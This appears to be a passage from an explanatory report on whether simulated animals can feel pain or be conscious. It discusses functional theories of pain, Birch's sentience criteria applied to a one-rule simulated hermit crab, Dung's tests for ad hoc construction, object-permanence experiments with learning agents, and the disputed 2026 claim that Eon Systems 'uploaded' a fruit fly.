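Tomasik makes the same argument about an agent with a life of fixed length, and notes that it also works for endless lives if future rewards are discounted. He finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on a minus sign. He also quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that a robot with shifted rewards would still yell for help when injured.

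This argument fails if the rat can end its life. Suppose its world has a ledge, and stepping off it ends the simulation with a value of 0. At first digging is worth 80, so the rat should stay. After the programmer subtracts 10 from every reward, digging is worth −20 and the rat should step off. Perhaps, then, an experience is bad if the creature would rather have no experience at all. Tomasik doubts this, because people would still tell pain from pleasure even if they knew exactly when they would die, and a simple program has no concept of death. The programmer also chose the value of 0, and the rat would stay if the ledge were worth −100.

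Tomasik prefers to call an experience negative if the agent tries to escape it and avoid it in future. This test can be ambiguous too, since a program that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. Animal brains may separate seeking from avoiding better than a single reward number does, because some evidence links dopamine to approach and serotonin to avoiding harm. A norn's reward and punishment chemicals also act on different connections, so punishment in a norn is more than a low reward, but this does not show that the norn feels it.

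### What pain does

Some philosophers think that the unpleasantness of pain consists in what pain does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes versions of this view in which damage signals become unpleasant through their effects on motivation. Borotschnig treats emotion in general as a process that influences memory, evaluation and the choice of action when time and information are limited. On such a functional view, a creature is in pain if damage puts it in a state that takes over its attention, makes it learn to avoid the cause and changes its current behavior.

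The norn's pain chemical influences learning and action, but it does not take over the norn's attention. The attention cells respond to objects in the world, so a norn in severe pain can go on looking at a ball. Grand and colleagues also left out chemical control of arousal and waited to see whether it would evolve. Genes can attach chemical receptors to many parts of the brain, so a new gene might let the pain chemical change how readily the attention cells fire. On the functional view, that would bring the norn closer to being in pain.

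The encyclopedia raises an objection to a related view, that pain is unpleasant because we want it to stop. The objection is that we want it to stop because it is unpleasant. A functionalist can reply that the unpleasantness is the whole pattern of effects, and that this pattern explains the particular wish for the pain to stop.

The functional view gets some support from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise the pain of a pinprick or a burn but it does not distress them. A programmer could produce something similar in a norn by changing one reaction, so that injury still raised the pain chemical but no longer released punishment. The norn would still register pain, and relief from it would still be rewarding, but being hurt would not teach it to avoid what hurt it.

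Dennett used similar cases to argue that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (Dennett, 1978), he imagines trying to prove a sceptic wrong by writing a pain program. He argues that we believe both that pain is necessarily awful and that people cannot be mistaken about their own pain. Yet some patients who have had a lobotomy or taken morphine sincerely say that they are in pain and do not find it awful. If both beliefs were true, these patients' pain would have to be awful, because all pain is, and also not awful, because they cannot be mistaken about it. Dennett concludes that nothing could be pain as we ordinarily understand it.

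A norn therefore cannot be in pain in the ordinary sense, however it is programmed. Neither can a person, so the argument does not show a weakness specific to computers. Critics reply that pain is only normally awful, or that ordinary people never held the two beliefs so strictly. According to the encyclopedia, patients who have had a lobotomy or taken morphine still react to pinpricks, and probably feel the unpleasantness of their lasting pain without minding it. If we revise the concept so that pain is normally awful, we can again ask whether a norn's state does enough to count as pain.

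### A body with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think machines could have something like feelings if they had to keep themselves intact. In their 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they describe feelings as mental expressions of the state of life in the body, which help to regulate behaviour. They propose building soft-bodied robots that would have to regulate their own condition. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports their view that robots lack feelings because nobody has designed them to represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states.

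In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) applied the idea to software. They built a neural network whose computing machinery was vulnerable to the things it had to recognise, so accurate recognition helped it regulate itself. When the relationship between data and labels changed, the network adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the change was fast. This suggests that vulnerability can help a system learn, but it does not show that the network felt anything.

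Norns have to keep up their energy to survive, so their hunger matters to them in one sense. But Grand and colleagues describe no way for starvation to impair a norn's thinking. A programmer could make low energy weaken the signals in the norn's brain, so that one bad decision about food would make the next decision harder. This would bring the norn closer to what Man and Damasio propose, unless the body at risk has to be physical, in which case no change to the program would be enough.

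*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) allows that a variable such as battery depletion could give an artificial agent something at stake. The variable must be unavoidable and must affect whether the agent can keep operating, not merely appear in a description of the agent. A norn's energy seems to meet these conditions within its own world. If a player used a cheat to stop norns from starving, the hunger chemical would still rise, but much less would depend on it.

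Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, identify feeling with a particular way of regulating needs under uncertainty. People normally breathe without thinking about it, but in a burning building automatic breathing is not enough. They have to try something new and find out whether it is working before it is too late. Solms and colleagues think feeling evolved to provide this information.

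On their account, a feeling registers a need as getting better or worse, and different needs feel different. If an animal added 8/10 of overheating to 8/10 of suffocation and tried only to reduce the total, it could cool itself down and still suffocate. A system that combines all needs into a single drive, such as Keramati and Gutkin's, would therefore also have to track each one separately. The animal also has to decide which need to attend to. Someone with a full bladder may notice it only at the end of a lecture, when they can do something about it.

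Solms and colleagues are developing a simulated agent with three needs. A separate program stores the true state of the agent's body and world, which the agent must infer from limited signals. They call the boundary between the agent and everything outside it a Markov blanket. The outside affects the agent only through its senses, and the agent affects the outside only through its actions. The agent estimates which need is most pressing, chooses a plan and adjusts its confidence as it sees what happens.

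Because the agent must infer its needs, it can be wrong about them. The researchers predict that it would keep returning to a place where false signals indicated that a need was being met, much as animals return to places where they have received drugs. Critics could say that this would show only that someone had hijacked its reward signal. Solms and colleagues reply that human addiction fits the same description, and that the mechanism matters more than the behaviour. They accept that an agent without feelings could behave this way if it had a faulty sensor.

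David Chalmers has argued that explaining a cognitive function never automatically explains experience. Solms and colleagues answer that feeling differs from functions such as vision, because a system that infers its own good and bad states from a limited point of view must experience them. This argument relies on two weaker senses of "subjective", being good or bad for a particular system and being limited to one point of view. A drought is bad for a particular plant, and a thermostat in a cold corner has limited and misleading information about a room, but neither fact suggests experience. Solms and colleagues need a further reason to think that combining such features produces experience, which is what Chalmers doubts.

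A norn has separate drives, but it reads them directly from its chemistry and has no uncertainty about how hungry it is, so on Solms's account it probably feels nothing. To change this, a programmer would have to hide the true energy level from the norn, give it unreliable signals about that level, and let its confidence in its estimates determine which need it tried to meet.

### Faint feelings, or none

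Tomasik thinks that even much simpler programs are slightly sentient. In his view, "conscious" is a loose category like "table", and no single feature of a brain determines whether it applies. He also finds it implausible that two completely unconscious parents once had a fully conscious child. Simple learning programs have crude versions of several relevant features, including goals, learning from reward and sharing information between their parts, so he gives them a very small moral weight.

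Tomasik suggests how little simple learning programs might matter by comparing them with a fruit fly, which he credits with about 100,000 neurons. He guesses that a fly might matter thousands of times more per learning update, but a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one. The learning programs on a graduate student's laptop might therefore matter about as much as one insect. He says he made up the figure for the fly.

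Even if sentience grows gradually, the simplest cases may have none. A child's vocabulary grows word by word, but a newborn knows no words. Tomasik can reply that we partly choose where to apply the word "conscious". But people who think there is a further fact about whether a program feels anything will not accept that our choice of words can settle it.

Tomasik thinks norns probably have slightly more sentience than the simplest learning programs, and that changes to their design could raise or lower the amount. He suggests that games could use characters that finish learning before release, which would reduce reward learning during play. For *Creatures*, he proposes that designers could make the pets faint, or even die, before a player could punish them too much.

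Others think that none of these features is enough for experience. McDermott describes the intuition that a computer could make all the same sensory distinctions as a person and still experience nothing. The same seems possible for a program that regulates its needs, however sophisticated. But McDermott argues that an intelligent robot would need something very much like consciousness, and that this is what we mean by human consciousness. Relying on what seems possible is also risky, since people who knew no chemistry could easily imagine water without hydrogen.

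Chalmers thinks that functions do not explain experience, but that experience always accompanies the right functions. On his view, adding another drive to a norn would not show that it felt anything, but giving it a brain organised like a real animal's might make it sentient. Those who deny that any program is enough for experience would say that even such a brain would not make it sentient on its own, although followers of Tononi would allow that running the norn on differently wired chips could affect whether it feels anything.

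## Do tests made for living animals work on simulated ones?

Governments ask biologists whether crabs and octopuses suffer, and biologists have to answer before philosophers agree about how functions relate to experience. These animals cannot describe their feelings and have brains very unlike ours, so biologists have listed signs of feeling that experimenters can test for. Experimenters can test for many of the same signs in a simulated animal.

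### Eight criteria for sentience

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, advised the British government on whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They judged more than 300 studies by eight criteria, four about the anatomy and chemistry of the nervous system and four about behaviour. The last column below, added for this report, gives a simple way for a programmer to imitate each criterion.

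| Criterion | Kind | Cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors for harmful stimuli | Anatomy | A variable that switches on when damage passes a threshold |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Anatomy | A line that adds two inputs |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | Anatomy | The damage variable appears in that line |
| 4. Responses to harm that painkillers, similar drugs or the body's own signalling chemicals alter | Anatomy and chemistry | A "drug" number that shrinks the damage signal |
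| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Behaviour | A comparison of two numbers |
| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Behaviour | A record of which limb was hit, and an animation of licking it |
| 7. Learning to associate harm with other things, or new ways to avoid it | Behaviour | A list of whatever came just before damage |
| 8. Valuing painkillers when injured | Behaviour | A reward for taking the "drug" while damaged |

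A program has no nerves, so it fails the first three criteria if they are read literally. If simulated counterparts count, a few dozen lines of code could meet all eight criteria.

Birch and colleagues regard no single criterion as conclusive. They call the evidence of sentience very strong if they are highly confident that an animal meets at least seven of their eight criteria, strong if it meets five or six, and substantial if it meets three or four. Octopuses meet seven, true crabs five, and hermit crabs and their close relatives three. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. On the loose reading, the few dozen lines of code would score higher than an octopus. But Birch and colleagues designed the scheme as a rule of thumb for animals that already seemed plausible candidates for sentience, and they never proposed applying it to software.

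### Shocks and shells

Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some kinds to others. In a 2009 study, Elwood and Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. At 8 volts, 8 of the 22 crabs in a kind of shell they dislike left it, but only 4 of the 33 in a kind they prefer did. Some of the crabs that left then attacked the shell. Shocked crabs that stayed were more ready than unshocked crabs to move into a new shell offered later. In a related experiment, the voltage rose in steps, and crabs left the poorer shells at 15.0 volts on average and the better ones at 17.7.

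A reflex that responded only to the shock would not depend on the quality of the shell. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the quality of the shell, as criterion 5 requires. Birch and colleagues nevertheless have only medium confidence that hermit crabs meet it. Both results barely reached statistical significance, and the two kinds of shell differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crab's abdomen in the poorer kind.

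In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) varied the smell of the water. Crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to abandon their shells when shocked, which makes sense if leaving is dangerous. But a strong smell of food also kept them in their shells, which is harder to explain if the crabs were weighing their options.

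A simulated crab can produce the original trade-off with one rule:

leave if shock > value of shell

Suppose simulated crabs differ in how much they value their shells, with values spread evenly between 7 and 15 for good shells and between 5 and 13 for poor ones. A shock of 8 drives out every crab that values its shell at less than 8. That is one eighth of the crabs in good shells, because (8 − 7)/8 = 1/8, and three eighths of those in poor shells, because (8 − 5)/8 = 3/8. About 4 of 33 crabs should therefore leave good shells and about 8 of 22 should leave poor ones, as in the real experiment. If the shock rises gradually, the simulated crabs leave poor shells at an average shock of 9 and good ones at 11, so the rule also reproduces the direction of the companion result.

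A few more lines of code would reproduce the other findings. If the smell of a predator adds 3 to the shell's value, fewer crabs leave. If each shock subtracts 1 from that value, a crab that stays in its shell will later be more likely to switch to another.

Part of criterion 5 is meant to exclude mechanisms that are too simple. The worm *C. elegans* tolerates more danger when it is hungry, but this may be only because hunger weakens its detection of threats. Birch and colleagues therefore ask for signs that an animal processes information centrally and values threats and rewards in a common currency. This requirement may exclude the worm but not the simulated crab, which compares shocks and shells on a single scale, in a single place.

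### Why the same result means less in a program

What a result tells us depends on how likely it was in any case. Suppose someone thinks that there is a 30% chance that hermit crabs are sentient. They expect sentient crabs to show the trade-off with a probability of 80%, and non-sentient crabs to show it with a probability of 40%. After seeing the trade-off, they should raise their estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%.

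For the simulated crab, the probability of the trade-off is 100% whether or not the program feels anything, because the rule guarantees it. Observing the trade-off therefore gives no reason to change an earlier estimate of whether the program feels.

We should also start with different estimates of how likely each crab is to feel anything. A hermit crab's nervous system shares a distant evolutionary origin with ours, and the animal does many things besides leaving shells. The simulated crab only leaves shells, and nobody would have suspected it of having feelings before the experiment.

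### Passing by design

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks such tests can still be useful for machines. In *Assessing tests of animal consciousness* (2022), he observes that a sufficiently ingenious designer could build a machine to pass almost any test of consciousness. If that were enough to discredit a test, hardly any would be left, for animals or machines. In later work, he concluded that we should restrict which machines a test applies to. A pass is good evidence only if it does not result from ad hoc construction, meaning that nobody built the machine specifically to pass.

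Dung borrows the idea of ad hoc construction from ad hoc hypotheses in science. A theory that predicts an eclipse gains more support from it than one adjusted afterwards to fit. Similarly, if a designer set out to make a program pass a test, that explains why it passes, and we don't need consciousness to explain it. Ad hoc construction has no exact definition, but Dung lists some signs of it. The system may contain behaviour or knowledge that is useful only for the test, it may have trained on the test or something very similar, or there may be no other reason to think it could be conscious. It counts in a system's favour if its ability surprised its designers, or if they built it before anyone thought of the test. The one-line crab shows every sign of being ad hoc.

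Dung holds that two systems with identical workings are equally ad hoc, whatever their designers intended. Suppose that simulated crabs evolve for a thousand generations in a world with only shells and shocks, and end up with exactly the rule above. Nobody wrote the rule, but selection tuned the crabs to a task almost identical to the test, so they are ad hoc too. Natural selection also tuned real hermit crabs to weigh shells against dangers, but it did so as part of making an animal that can feed, fight, mate and navigate. A simulated crab that evolved to do all these things in a varied world, and then turned out to trade shocks against shells, would be a much better candidate.

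In 2023, Jonathan Birch, who led the 2021 review, and the philosopher Kristin Andrews gave a related warning about what they called the gaming problem, in which a system can reproduce the markers of sentience without being sentient. They were especially worried about language models, which can mimic how people express feelings because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. A simulated animal can mimic behaviour in much the same way. If the virtual rat of 2024 had been trained to match recordings that included rats licking an injured paw, it would probably have learned to lick its paw, and an observer could have judged that it met criterion 6. The recordings would explain the licking, even though no programmer had thought about pain.

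Dung thinks that the best tests for animals also work on machines, as long as the machines were not built specifically to pass them. One test uses masking, in which a second image follows a first so quickly that people do not consciously see the first, although it can still influence them. The experimenter chooses several kinds of learning that seem easier for people when they are conscious of what they are learning about, such as linking two events separated by a pause. If an animal is capable of all of them, and masking disables them together, consciousness is a plausible common cause of these abilities.

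The other test looks for opposite effects of conscious and unconscious perception. Dung describes an experiment in which people and rhesus monkeys had to spot a target on one side of a screen. Just beforehand, a cue always appeared on the opposite side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, it slowed them down, and the people reported that they had not seen it.

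An experimenter could try this on a simulated rat with simulated eyes by flashing a light on the left whenever food was about to appear on the right. If long flashes helped the rat and short ones misled it, and it had not been trained on anything similar, the match with monkeys and people would be surprising. A norn could not take this test, because its senses register that food is in view but form no image that a second image could mask.

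### Can anyone check that a test works on machines?

Browning and Veit (2020) argue in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* that, even if nobody games a test of consciousness, we cannot check it against creatures already known to be conscious or not, as we would check a thermometer against known temperatures. Researchers instead compare what people do consciously with what they do unconsciously. For example, people can learn that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye a little later, but apparently not if masking keeps them from being aware of the tone.

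This shows only that the unconscious processes of a conscious creature cannot manage the task, not that a creature with no consciousness would fail. Browning and Veit compare this approach to looking for signs of life by studying the differences between living and dead animals. Dead animals decompose and living ones do not, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a rock is alive because it is not decomposing.

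Browning and Veit see a second problem in applying a test made for people to other creatures. For animals, shared ancestry and similar nervous systems give some reason to expect that similar behaviour has similar causes. This reason is weaker for an octopus than for a dog, but it still applies. Machines share neither our ancestry nor our anatomy. Browning and Veit suggest that even if no evolved animal could make complex trade-offs without consciousness, a program might do so by assigning weights to different values.

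Dung accepts the problem is real but thinks closer similarities gradually strengthen the case for consciousness, especially when theories of consciousness also support them. He believes a machine that passed his preferred tests without being built specifically to pass them would have about as good a claim to consciousness as a bee or an octopus.

That seems too generous. Excluding ad hoc systems rules out one rival explanation, that the designers put the behaviour there. It doesn't rule out the one Browning and Veit have in mind, that training produced the same behaviour as in animals but without consciousness. An octopus has neurons and shares a long evolutionary history with us, so this explanation is less likely for an octopus than for the simulated rat. Even so, unless we are certain that machines cannot be conscious, a surprising pass should somewhat raise our estimate of the probability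 that the rat is conscious. Browning and Veit recommend combining several kinds of evidence that don't all rest on the same assumptions, and taking precautions where there is some reason to suspect consciousness.

### Looking for hidden food

Psychologists also test what animals understand, and a pass on these tests is easier to interpret. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual arena with simulated physics and 900 tasks, many of which imitate experiments on animals. One of its ten levels tests object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

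*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs that developers had entered in a 2019 competition. The developers knew which objects the arena could contain but not what the tasks would be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 over 40 tasks and the programs averaged 0.34. The two groups performed similarly at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools, but none of the programs passed the object permanence level on average. The children had twice as long as the programs for each task, because adults in a pilot study had struggled with the controls.

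One of the best programs had received rewards during training for moving upwards, so it headed for ramps. This helped it win the competition but had little to do with understanding objects.

A later experiment was designed to expose such shortcuts. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three kinds of task:

- Cups: food falls into one of three enclosures, and the player must choose the right ramp, because there is no way back out.
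- Grid: food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- Rolling food: food rolls away to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out while it is still midway between the two sides, so the player has to work out where it went.

Going to where the food was last visible works for the cups and the grid, but not when the lights go out. Heading for the largest wall often works for the rolling food, but doesn't help with the cups or the grid. A player that does well on all three tasks is therefore unlikely to be relying on either trick. Each task also had a control version in which the food stayed visible, to distinguish players that didn't know where the food was from those that couldn't reach it.

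The researchers tested 30 children aged four to seven and two kinds of learning program, PPO and Dreamer-v3. PPO learns which actions bring rewards, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict how its surroundings will change. For comparison, they included programs that acted at random and one that followed a few fixed rules: approach visible food, avoid danger zones and go around walls. The rule-based program could not remember anything out of sight. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first with visible food and then with hidden food. The PPO and Dreamer figures are for versions that had practised on all the visible-food tasks.

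| | Cups: visible / hidden | Grid: visible / hidden | Rolling food: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| PPO | 6 / 0 | 37 / 0 | 12 / 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Fixed rules | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
| Children | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |

Dreamer was about as good as the children at reaching visible food in the grid, but when the food was hidden, its score fell from 70% to 6%, while the children's hardly changed. Some other versions of the programs were also trained on 300 hidden-food tasks, but the best of these scored only 25% with hidden rolling food and 7% or less in the other two tasks.

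The rule-based program had no object permanence, yet it found hidden rolling food 49% of the time, presumably because going around walls often brought the food back into view. A researcher who used only that task, without the control version or the rule-based program for comparison, might have concluded that a program with this score remembered the food. Voudouris and colleagues found no robust object permanence in any of the programs, although even day-old chicks have shown it. Their result covers two learning methods with particular training in 2024, and does not show that all learning programs must fail.

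A programmer can also build the ability in. In 2002 Damian Isla and Bruce Blumberg, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a synthetic dog that kept track of objects it could no longer see. The dog mapped the probability that an object was in each place. While the object was out of sight, the probability gradually spread to neighbouring places, because the object might have moved. If the dog looked in a place and did not find the object, the probability for that place fell to zero and the others rose to compensate.

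Suppose a ball disappears among four bushes, and the dog gives them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. It looks behind the first and finds nothing. If we ignore any spreading of the probabilities in the meantime, the remaining three add to 50%, so dividing each by 0.5 gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The dog therefore tries the second bush next.

This dog has object persistence only because its designers wanted it to, but that matters less here than it did for the crab. Weighing the value of a shell against avoiding a shock is only a sign of pain, which a program can produce without feeling any. But keeping track of a hidden ball is the ability itself, much as a program that adds 7 and 5 really adds them. The designers' intentions do cast doubt on how far the ability extends. The dog might track a ball behind a bush but lose track of one inside a box that someone carries away, so a researcher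 would need to test situations the designers had not planned for.

### Looking inside for what the theories require

Because behaviour is easy to imitate, some researchers prefer to examine how a system works. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of fourteen "indicator properties" in 2023 and defended the method in 2025. Negro and Mudrik explain in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that researchers derive these properties from theories in which consciousness depends on computation, and that the more of them a system has, the more likely it is to be conscious.

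Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind contains many specialised processes that compete for a limited shared space, and that information becomes conscious when it wins a place there and becomes available to all the processes. A researcher can look for such a space in a program's design. The competition among a norn's attention cells partly fits this description, but the winner mainly guides the norn's next action, whereas the contents of a global workspace would also be available to processes such as memory and planning.

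Two of the fourteen indicators are especially relevant to simulated animals. Agency requires a system to learn from feedback and choose its outputs in pursuit of goals. Embodiment requires it to model how its outputs affect its inputs, and to use that model to perceive or to control its movements. Having a body is not enough to meet the embodiment indicator, though the indicator does not rule out simulated bodies.

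The 2023 report applied these two indicators to a virtual rodent that Josh Merel and colleagues had presented in 2019, a predecessor of the 2024 virtual rat. The rodent had a jointed body and learned by trial and error to jump gaps, forage in a maze, climb out of hilly ground and tap a ball twice with the right timing. This learning was good evidence of agency, but embodiment was less certain. A model of how its movements change what it senses would make such a complicated body easier to control, but the rodent's good performance does not prove that its network had learned one. According to the report, a DeepMind agent called AdA, which learned to play many games in a simulated world, was more likely to meet the embodiment requirement, although it had no complicated body to control.

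Examining a simulation's internal workings makes mimicry less of a problem, because licking its paw only to match a recording would not give a simulated rat any of the indicators. But a programmer can still build a trivial version of almost any indicator, such as one shared variable that three short routines compete to set and then all read. Whether that counts as a workspace depends on how much detail the theory requires, which theories developed for human brains seldom specify. The method also relies on theories that disagree with each other, and someone who doubts that consciousness is a matter of computation has no reason to accept the list of indicators.

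Most of the indicators also provide little evidence about whether anything feels good or bad. Browning and Veit point out that a machine might be conscious of its surroundings without feeling pleasure or suffering. A simulated rat with a perfect global workspace might consciously see its food, yet not mind going without it. To find out whether its hunger was unpleasant, researchers would need indicators drawn from theories of affect, such as Solms and colleagues' proposal that feeling arises when a creature has to infer its own needs.

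## Does copying a real animal's nervous system bring its mind along?

Anyone looking inside a simulated animal for signs of consciousness must first decide which theory of consciousness to trust. Copying a real animal's nervous system seems to avoid that choice. If a fruit fly has a mind, and its mind depends on how its neurons affect one another, then a good enough copy should have that mind too, whichever of those effects turn out to matter. In March 2026 a company announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and much of the dispute that followed was about how good a copy has to be.

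### One rule for every neuron

Copying a fly's brain begins with a connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. Researchers stain the brain with heavy metals, slice it thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, but human checking of the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The map covers about 140,000 neurons and includes the number of synapses, or points of contact, in each connection.

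In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same simplified behaviour, called leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron adds up the signals it receives while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. Every synapse had the same strength, so a connection with 100 synapses was ten times as strong as one with 10. Whether a neuron excited or inhibited others depended on its chemical transmitter, which software had inferred from the images.

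Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) give the model's settings in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage has to rise by 7. Each synapse supplies 0.275 millivolts of input, but the input fades within a few thousandths of a second and the voltage responds slowly, so the voltage rises by at most about 16% of the input. A neuron with 100 synapses onto a target neuron therefore supplies 27.5 millivolts but raises the target's voltage by about 4.3, too little to make it fire. Two such neurons firing together raise it by about 8.7, which is enough. If a third neuron with 100 inhibitory synapses onto the target fires at the same moment, it cancels one of them and the target does not fire.

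Shiu and colleagues tuned only one parameter of their fly model, synapse strength, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis for feeding. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of its predictions, even though all neurons in the model behave alike. But Mineault points out that a connectome does not record the exact strength of a synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of each neuron.

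### Eon's fly

Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that gave the model a body. Its film shows a fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust from its antennae and then going on to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the loop behind the film:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Touching sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
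2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 thousandths of a second.
3. The program reads a few output neurons that Eon selected. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering and oDN1 controls forward speed, while MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Ready-made controllers convert these signals into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

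The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model doesn't compute where each leg goes. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable if we only want to know where the fly will go. But Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, which in a real fly turns signals from more than 1,000 descending neurons into steps.

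In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon was more cautious in its technical post two days later. It acknowledged that it had chosen the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, and that activity in the visual system hardly influenced what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormonal changes were largely missing. Eon also warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

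Robert Hart, a journalist at The Verge, could not establish what the 91% measured. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, also complains that Eon never explained the figure, and adds that "the fly does not fly". Jonathan Birch, who led the review of sentience in octopuses and crabs, thinks nobody should speak of an "uploaded animal", because Eon is aiming at whole-brain emulation, which leaves out the rest of the animal. The philosopher Tom McClelland allows that Eon may at best have uploaded some of the fly's mind, and so some of the fly.

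Hart also asks which fly Eon is supposed to have uploaded, since the simulation's parts come from several animals. A composite could perhaps have a mind, but it would not be the mind of any fly that had lived.

Andregg told Hart that he and his collaborators think the fly is conscious "in a limited sense", because it can smell, see and taste. Seeing is the least convincing of these examples, because the simulated vision has so little effect on behaviour. Taste does affect behaviour, but the evidence is only that a signal travels from taste neurons to a feeding neuron, which could happen in a reflex without any experience.

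The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains how a capable simulated body can hide the faults of a bad brain model. The foundation, which supports brain emulation research, points out that controllers already able to balance and walk can turn even random signals into fly-like movement. Eon's virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A script with three rules (groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) could produce much the same film.

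Shiu conceded part of this in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) reserve "digital twin" for a model of one individual animal that researchers keep updating with measurements from that animal. Eon's fly fits their broader category of neuromechanical models, which join a simulated body to simulated neural activity.

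### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd simulated animal. *The digital sphinx* combines a simulated fly's body with the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs. The team connected signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random and left the worm's own connections unchanged. They put an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by trial and error to reproduce the movements of real flies. The simulated animal learned to walk like a fly.

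Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence of a realistic brain. If the part that connects the brain to the body can learn enough, a brain from the wrong animal can produce the right behaviour. Mineault found similar problems in September 2026, when the release of another fly connectome led to videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. In one video, the fly played a game of hitting blocks in time to music. The video's maker admitted that it had trained on a single track and could not play others.

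It is less clear how far the sphinx counts against Eon. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its components, whereas Eon describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. On either account, the walking comes from something other than the copied brain. The sphinx does not undermine the original predictions about feeding and grooming, because Shiu's team tested those on living flies, without a trained body.

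The journal eLife published three reviews with the sphinx paper. Brunton's team had suggested that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's equally well, and one reviewer asked them to test this. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically. The trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring to time the fly's steps, in which case the worm's brain was contributing something. One of the two doubted that the same approach would work as well for a task such as navigating by sight.

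The same reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. Even if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly, watching the model walk would not have told them whether the connectome mattered. To find out, they could have scrambled the connections to see if the behaviour got worse, or compared the model's internal activity with that of a living fly. Other researchers did both later in 2026.

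### A fly that nobody trained

In October, Minnick and colleagues ran a connectome without training any part of it. Their network has 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and uses Shiu's settings unchanged. They connected it to a simulated body with two handwritten rules. One converts smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. The other uses the activity of the leg motor neurons to set how far each leg moves, and adjusts the steering based on the activity of a few other neurons. The body's own controller still supplies the walking rhythm.

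Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, explored nine arenas containing walls and a total of 32 odour sources. On average they reached 95% of the sources. The researchers then rewired the network at random, so that each neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effect but connected to different neurons. The rewired flies reached 18%. A simulated random walk at the same speed reached about 7%.

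Another control tested whether the flies needed their senses. The researchers recorded each fly's leg commands and replayed them in a body that started facing 30 degrees to one side. These bodies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle but could use their senses.

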